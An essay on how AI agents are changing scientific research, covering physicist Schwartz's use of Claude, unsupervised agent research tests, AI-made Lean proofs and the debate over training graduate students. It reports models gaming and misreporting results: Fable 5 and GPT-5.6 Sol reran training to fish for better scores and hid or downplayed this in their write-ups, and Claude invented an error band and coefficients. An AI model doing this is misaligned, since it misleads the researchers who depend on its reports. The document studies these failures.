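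The agent users in the survey had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than colleagues in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more new papers to journals. Journal papers may take longer, or agents may be more useful for starting projects than for finishing them. People who adopt new tools early may also have been more productive to begin with. Schwartz's 36 manuscripts are also all preprints or working papers. A randomised experiment now under way gives some researchers access to Claude Code, and should separate the effect of the tool from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't.

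The three scientists Mackenzie interviewed about Claude Science all planned to keep using it. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said that its suggested next steps for an analysis often included his own top three and a couple he hadn't thought of. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle liked being able to trace each fact in a literature review to its source, but found the model weak at judging the quality of the papers it cited.

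Lecoq also thought people were better than AI at connecting distant concepts, at least where the connection isn't in the training data. Schwartz relies on Claude to connect distant concepts. They may both be right, since Schwartz asks for a known method that fits a known equation, whereas a good review has to draw connections that nobody has written down. Anthropic gave both Lecoq and Francis early access, and three people are too few to settle the question.

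### Tests of agents that worked alone

Two groups tested what a model does with an open-ended research question and no supervisor, which the usage figures can't show. Both tests were in machine learning, the field the models' developers know best.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent had six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It also had full access to the web, but the answers weren't online. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

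They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the researchers' own. But they then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats over dozens of rounds of revision.

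Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Conference reviewing is also noisy. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline where such noise usually matters. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

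Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used a numerical target instead of graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for the last stage of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and with equal training time the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

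Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so if a useless method is run ten times, its best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. The models' working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. This was the same kind of cheating as Claude's invented error band in the March project, so models were still doing it after ten months of progress.

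The BootLoops paper doesn't test how much it helps a model to know the right method in advance, but Epoch came close to doing so. Newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models by partly rebuilding that method, though its output didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments went poorly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but no model matched the human result. For this task, then, both finding the method and carrying it out were obstacles.

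The most useful comparison is between Epoch's test and the nine-loop calculation, because Fable 5.1 worked on both with little or no human help. It finished the calculation, for which it had a published recipe, but in Epoch's test it abandoned a training method it also knew. In the bootstrap, a mistake shows up as a broken rule or a mismatch between exact numbers. In machine learning, a correct method can score poorly because of a bad setting or bad luck, so it is hard to tell whether to continue. This supports Schwartz's view that the choice of problem matters a great deal. It also suggests that a numerical target isn't enough to make a problem Claude-shaped if each check is slow and noisy.

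The tests provide less evidence about BootLoops itself. Schwartz began building the toolkit with Fable 5, the model that failed Epoch's test, but he supervised it. Nobody has tested Fable 5 in machine learning with someone like Schwartz correcting it, or in his 18 fields without him.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

These failures contrast with a few months of strong results in mathematics. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Working mostly on its own for 11 days, Claude wrote the new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

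Four days later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Von Hippel puts the cost at \$15 million. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started using the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

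Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

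The famous conjectures fit Schwartz's criteria only partly. No other field had a ready-made method for proving them. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, calling the construction in OpenAI's October proof completely new. But the proofs can be checked in the best possible way, because Lean verifies the whole argument and people only need to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Nobody doubts that the conjectures are important, so the model also didn't have to choose a question.

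So mathematics with computer-checked proofs is probably the type of problem best suited to these models, and its successes support the view that easy checking matters more than breadth of knowledge. But the mismatch between the models and the problems is also shrinking. Lean is more than ten years old, and checking proofs was just as easy with earlier models, but they couldn't prove these theorems. Proofs of millions of lines also require one agent, or thousands, to keep to one goal for days, which is much of what Schwartz found missing in December 2025.

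Progress on judgement is harder to see. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The research tests used older models, and in November the evaluation group METR found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Fable 5. If the original researchers accepted some of those, it would be better evidence that the mismatch is closing than another famous proof, because no program can decide whether a paper is worth publishing the way Lean can check a proof.

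## What scientists should still learn

Even if models soon do most of the technical work, someone has to judge the results, and universities have to decide how students will learn to do that. Schwartz wrote in October, "I still don't know how to train graduate students," and Zinner reports that the feeling had become more acute since the spring.

### Python, taste and experiments

Goodtech's headline put "Stop learning Python" in quotation marks, as if Schwartz had said it. According to Zinner's milder report of the essay, Schwartz would have recommended a Python course for engineers two years ago but now considers it unnecessary. His reason is that Claude quickly reproduced the results of his old papers, a job he might once have given a graduate student.

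Students could drop the course and still learn programming. In the March project, Schwartz spent hours debugging before he discovered that Claude had replaced a formula with a simpler one. Someone who couldn't read code would have had little chance of noticing. It is probably safer for students to skip memorising syntax than to skip learning how to tell what a program does.

The skill Schwartz values most is taste, a sense of which research directions might lead somewhere. In March, he said taste is what models lack. He thinks they are creative enough but can't tell which paths are promising before trying them. Taste is hard to teach in a course, and in his view people acquire it through long experience, in carpentry as much as in physics. He also kept writing his own papers, partly because writing helps him think.

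By October, working with Claude had taught Schwartz when to let it continue a calculation and when to push it towards a better method, since its own estimates of how long a calculation would take were unreliable. According to Zinner, he still found it unable to help with deep conceptual questions, which is a good reason for students to spend time on them.

His March advice to students was more practical. They should get to know the models, learn what they do badly, and not give up on them after one made-up answer. Those who want a career in science should look into experimental fields, because Claude can't work out what is in a human cell by computation alone. Much experimental work also involves tasks like tightening a steel flange by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber, and a robotic hand that could do this safely would be very difficult and expensive to build. This is sensible advice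 about which jobs will last, but it doesn't help a student who wants to be the one checking Claude's physics.

The biggest change since March is in the example Schwartz sets. He predicted then that scientists would use the extra speed to work on harder problems, "quality, not quantity", and saw no reason to write a paper every two weeks. By October he and his collaborators had 36 manuscripts. He also described the model differently. In March he called it a second-year student, which could lead an adviser to ask why they still need human students. In October he wrote of treating Claude "like the collaborator it actually is", with strengths and weaknesses quite unlike a student's, which gives an adviser more reason to want both Claude and students.

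Fernandez del Castillo (2026), a fourth-year biophysics doctoral student at Harvard, calls the March advice "myopic enthusiasm" in *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment*. In his reading, Schwartz treats graduate students as labour that eats, sleeps and learns slowly, and universities might be able to stop training people in theoretical science. Schwartz didn't propose that, and wrote that he had no great answers about what students should do. But he did imagine that in about ten years theoretical physics might survive the way music theory does, as a discipline for people who enjoy it.

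Fernandez del Castillo has a point that comparing two weeks with one to two years treats the time a student spends learning the subject as a delay. For the student, that learning is the purpose of the project.

### Routine work as training

The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis made the fullest case against handing over routine work in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), published on the blog ergosphere a week after *Vibe physics*. He imagines a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that would take the professor a month or two and should take a beginner a year. Alice reads papers pencil in hand and debugs her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each publishes one solid paper, and the professor can't tell them apart in the weekly meetings. But Alice has learned to see when something is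 wrong with a graph, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

Karamanis doesn't think Bob is stupid, since hiring committees count papers and an agent might give him three instead of one. The department also has little reason to intervene, because it needs the papers and most doctoral students leave academia within a few years of finishing.

The argument depends on how people learn to sense that a result is wrong before they can explain why. Karamanis thinks they learn this through years of failing at routine work. Nobody can tell in advance which afternoon of debugging will teach something important, so a student can't keep the useful part and give the rest to a machine. If Karamanis is right, a generation of students like Bob would be unable to supervise the agents they depend on.

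He uses agents, as do most of his research group. He doesn't mind scientists talking an idea over with a model or asking it for a forgotten plotting command, but he objects to their relying on it to choose the method, interpret the data or write the argument. He says his colleagues get good results from agents because they first learned to do the work slowly.

Schwartz is Karamanis's main example. Karamanis argues that the March experiment succeeded because "the supervision is the physics", and that Schwartz could supervise because he had done the routine work decades earlier. Karamanis adds, not quite fairly, that Schwartz doesn't mention how much such work matters to a beginner. Schwartz wrote that grunt work is "one of the main mechanisms by which grad students learn", though in the same sentence he called delegating it a welcome relief. So they agree on what students stand to lose. Karamanis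 wants students to do the work anyway, and Schwartz has no replacement for it.

Karamanis tells people who advise waiting for better models that these will widen the range of problems an agent can handle but won't remove the need for someone who understands the physics. Events since March have weakened this argument in mathematics, where a computer can check a whole proof and nobody needs an instinct for what looks wrong, but most of physics has no such checker. Better models may even make supervision harder to learn, because students will see fewer mistakes and the remaining ones will be subtler.

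Zinner raises a similar worry more cautiously. Schwartz spent weeks coding without finding the better algorithm that Claude pointed out, so the work left him unaware of something useful about his own problem. Writing and checking the code may still have helped him understand the calculation. His account doesn't distinguish what he learned by doing the work from the labour a model can now do for him. Zinner adds that a student asked to spend weeks on the same job could reasonably ask what they were supposed to learn from it.

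Vass (2026) gives a different reply in *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them*, written in conversation with Claude. Vass argues that science exists to produce knowledge rather than scientists, and that graduate schools should admit fewer students and only competent ones. In Vass's view, if Bob can't tell when Claude is inventing coefficients, he should never have been admitted. But even Schwartz missed the error in his paper's central formula at first, so no entrance exam could select 22-year-olds who would reliably catch such errors.

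Vass also agrees with Karamanis more than his title suggests, since he would ban AI below doctoral level if anyone could enforce it. His most useful proposal is a demanding oral exam that makes students explain every result from the ground up. It would give Bob a reason to understand his paper, which the present system doesn't.

### Judging a calculation without having done it

It is not yet known whether a person can learn to judge calculations without having done them. Karamanis writes that Schwartz distrusted a term containing the logarithm of 3 because he had computed similar terms by hand many times. That is plausible, but Schwartz wrote only that the term seemed off. His experience can't answer the question, because he and every other expert of his generation learned the subject while doing the calculations. There are not yet any senior physicists who learned the subject with agents,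 so no comparison is possible.

The errors Schwartz caught suggest that hand calculation matters more for some kinds of checking than for others. Careful reading was enough to catch the skipped tasks and invented coefficients. Knowing which standard tests to demand takes training, but a student could learn a list of them from an adviser or a textbook. The wrong jet function was harder to catch because the formula containing it looked natural, even to him. To see the mistake, he had to understand what the function was supposed to measure.

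But a student might come to understand what a function measures without calculating it a hundred times, by deriving it once, explaining it to a sceptical adviser, or looking for mistakes in other people's derivations. Advisers already approve calculations they have never done, and physicists have long left much of their algebra to programs such as Mathematica. Almost all of those advisers did similar calculations when they were young, though. So it is probably safe for scientists to judge a calculation they haven't done, but risky if they have never done a similar one. It is hard to say how many similar calculations are enough, and Karamanis's argument gives no way to find out, because he thinks the valuable hours can't be identified beforehand.

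### Experiments on learning with AI

In the most relevant randomised trial, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with access to an AI assistant and some without, and then tested them all without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise difficult skills, those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the task significantly faster. The trial came out of Anthropic, which has no commercial interest in finding that AI help harms learning.

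The difference is 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. With only 52 people, the estimate is rough. The true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists the sample size as 64, but the reported p-value of 0.010 fits two groups of 26 better.

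The participants who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores, which is consistent with Karamanis's argument. But the trial didn't randomly assign people to delegate, and developers who were struggling or not very interested may have been more likely to hand everything over. The overall comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem.

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people understood the concepts, could read code and could find bugs in it. A supervisor of agents needs these skills, so the result is evidence against the idea that students will pick them up while an agent does the programming. A trial that only showed that AI users remember less syntax wouldn't worry Schwartz, because he thinks they no longer need it.

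Other trials show that how the AI helps makes a large difference. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. The plain version raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI those students did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. The hint version raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

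At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 students in an introductory physics course learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

But in both experiments, the teachers had given their tutors correct solutions. A doctoral student's research problem has no known solution, and the agent may be wrong. The agent also has to solve a new integral before it can hold back the answer, and by then it has done the student's work.

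### From an hour to a doctorate

The trial with developers lasted a single short session and tested people straight afterwards, whereas a doctorate takes five years or more. The gap in learning might disappear over that time, since students meet the same ideas repeatedly and have advisers who ask questions. It might also grow, if a student who didn't understand the first method relies on an agent for the second and third. A short trial is good evidence that people learn less from a task when a model does it for them, but it can't show whether students end up as worse scientists.

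Observational data don't fill the gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* finds that newer groups of users practise differently, in a style consistent with AI use, and that the change isn't simply due to established users adopting AI, but it doesn't claim that AI caused the change. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. Exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes, so a university can't measure the effect of AI by comparing its grades on the two.

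Laboratories may change before anyone has better evidence. Zinner cites the *Nature* study of 41 million papers, in which papers that used AI had about two junior scientists each, compared with nearly three for other papers. Juniors who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, judging by when they first appeared as last author. Most of those papers predate generative AI, and ambitious juniors may have been quicker to adopt AI. But if professors who use agents take on fewer students, fewer people will get an apprenticeship of either kind.

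A study could settle the disagreement by following doctoral students for several years. Three groups would spend equal time learning the same techniques. The first would do the calculations by hand, the second would have an agent do them, and the third would do few calculations and instead look for errors in agents' work. The third group would directly test whether people can learn to judge calculations without doing them. A year or two later, all the students would review new AI-written calculations, some with planted errors, using any tools they liked. The scoring would count false alarms as well as errors found, so that a student who flagged everything wouldn't get a perfect score.

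For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

students. A lasting effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial would take about 29 per group, but an effect of 0.3 would take about 174, more theoretical physics students than any one department has. Several universities would have to take part, or each student could learn different techniques in different ways, which would reduce the number needed.

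Keeping the first group away from Claude for years would be the hardest part. Karamanis and Vass both think bans on AI can't be enforced. Researchers could still compare the groups as assigned, but secret use of agents would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.
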